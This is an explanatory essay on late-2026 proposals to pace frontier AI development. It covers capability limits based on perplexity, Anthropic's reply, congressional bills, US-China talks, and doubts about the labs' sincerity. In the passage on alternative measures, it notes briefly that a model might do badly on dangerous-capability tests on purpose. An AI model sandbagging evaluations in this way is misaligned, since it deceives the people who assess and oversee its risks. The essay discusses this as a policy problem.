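On 30 November Altman and Brockman proposed that the labs agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. Unlike the accord, the proposal would restrict capability itself. A lab would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits would change over time. Altman and Brockman said they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026).

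Labs could still race to a limit on how capable a model may be, then wait for permission to pass it. But the limit would weaken the race, because a lab that arrived early would gain little until it could show that going further was safe. Labs would then compete to make the best case for their safeguards, which would be much better than the present race, provided someone independent judged the cases.

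A limit also needs a measure of capability, and Altman and Brockman suggested one from Pachocki called perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. The model reads a passage and, before each word, gives a probability to every word that might come next. If p is the probability it gave to the word that actually came, then over n words

Perplexity = exp(−(1/n) × the sum of ln p)

A model that gives every correct word a probability of 1/4 has a perplexity of 4, so it is as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely words. If that probability rises to 1/2, its perplexity falls to 2. Because a lower score is better, a limit on capability would bar models from scoring below a set level without permission. Any lab can calculate perplexity on an agreed set of texts, and the score tends to improve smoothly as developers train larger models on more data.

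Anthropic's Jared Kaplan replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's perplexity figures but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable, that labs could easily game it, and that a limit based on it would push them towards more reinforcement learning. He offered to work with others on a better measure.

The last objection is particularly serious because reinforcement learning can make a model much better at hacking or research without making it any better at predicting ordinary text. A lab that had reached the floor could therefore keep improving its models this way and stay within the limit. OpenAI paused this kind of training after the Hugging Face incident because it can give a very capable model tools and network access. A limit on perplexity alone might leave the most worrying training unrestricted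 and encourage labs to do more of it.

Tests of dangerous abilities would more directly measure what matters, but a model might do badly on purpose, and a test can become too easy within months. A limit on the computing power used for capability research, like the one the AI Futures Project proposes, avoids having to measure ability, but a lab that found a more efficient method could still advance quickly within it. Several measures together would be harder to game, but there would be more arguments about whether a lab had crossed the line. Still, Kaplan's reply was itself useful evidence, since Anthropic published figures that help a direct competitor compare the two companies' models.

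### Bills and talks

By 4 December members of Congress had put forward three major proposals on frontier AI, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). All three would let the government block dangerous models, but only the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would let it require limits on how fast capabilities grow. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company released an advanced model, which might delay sales without slowing the underlying research.

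None of these proposals is law, and most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take effect 18 months after it passed. The full-speed takeoff in the AI Futures Project's example also lasts 18 months, so even if Congress passed the act on the day such a takeoff began, its limits on speed might not take effect until the takeoff was ending.

Talks with China have done less to affect the pace of development. After a summit in September, the US and Chinese governments announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents. Trump then rejected calls to work with China on AI safety (The Star, *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety*, 2026). *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026) reports that after meeting President Xi in Shenzhen in November, Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details. The incident channel could help each country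 learn what had gone wrong in the other, and negotiators could use the dialogue to prepare ways to verify a slowdown, as IFP recommends. So far neither country has agreed to slow down, and nothing comparable to the negotiated slowdown in Plan A is under discussion.

### Whether the companies mean it

Some critics think the companies want rules that protect their own position. Fudenberg and Koh cite warnings that government intervention could mainly benefit established firms and their profits. A speed limit on all developers would tend to preserve their current ranking, because followers would have to slow down along with the leaders. It would also leave more computing power for serving customers, which would help the leaders most because they have the most customers. A limit that applied only above a certain level of capability would protect the leaders less, since smaller companies could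 catch up to that level while the leaders waited. The companies' self-interest is real, but it doesn't show that the danger is imaginary. Many of the July signatories were researchers, and more than a fifth of those who signed on the first day withheld their names, so that group was unlikely to be seeking publicity.

A harder criticism is that the companies keep asking the government to do what they could do themselves. In early September, the sponsors of three state AI safety laws published a letter through the New York State Assembly (2026) calling on the labs to set up a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework" immediately. They thought such coordination was probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe. Alex Bores, a member of the Assembly, accused technology companies of having long said one thing while paying lobbyists to do the opposite. He pointed out that OpenAI had tried in several states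 to weaken or defeat proposals for compulsory outside audits.

The companies' defenders reply that no lab can verify a rival's slowdown or hold a foreign rival to one, and that a company that stopped alone would fall behind less cautious competitors. Competition law is another obstacle. Gan notes that even the accord's regular meetings on safety standards may raise antitrust concerns, and a pact to develop new products more slowly would raise more.

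These are good reasons for wanting the government's help with a long slowdown, but they don't explain opposition to compulsory audits, which would apply to competitors too and make a later agreement easier to check. A company could still publish the share of its computing power that it uses for capability research, let outside auditors confirm the figure, and promise to cut it if its main rivals did the same. The Justice Department could help without waiting for Congress, because companies can ask it in advance whether it would challenge such a plan.
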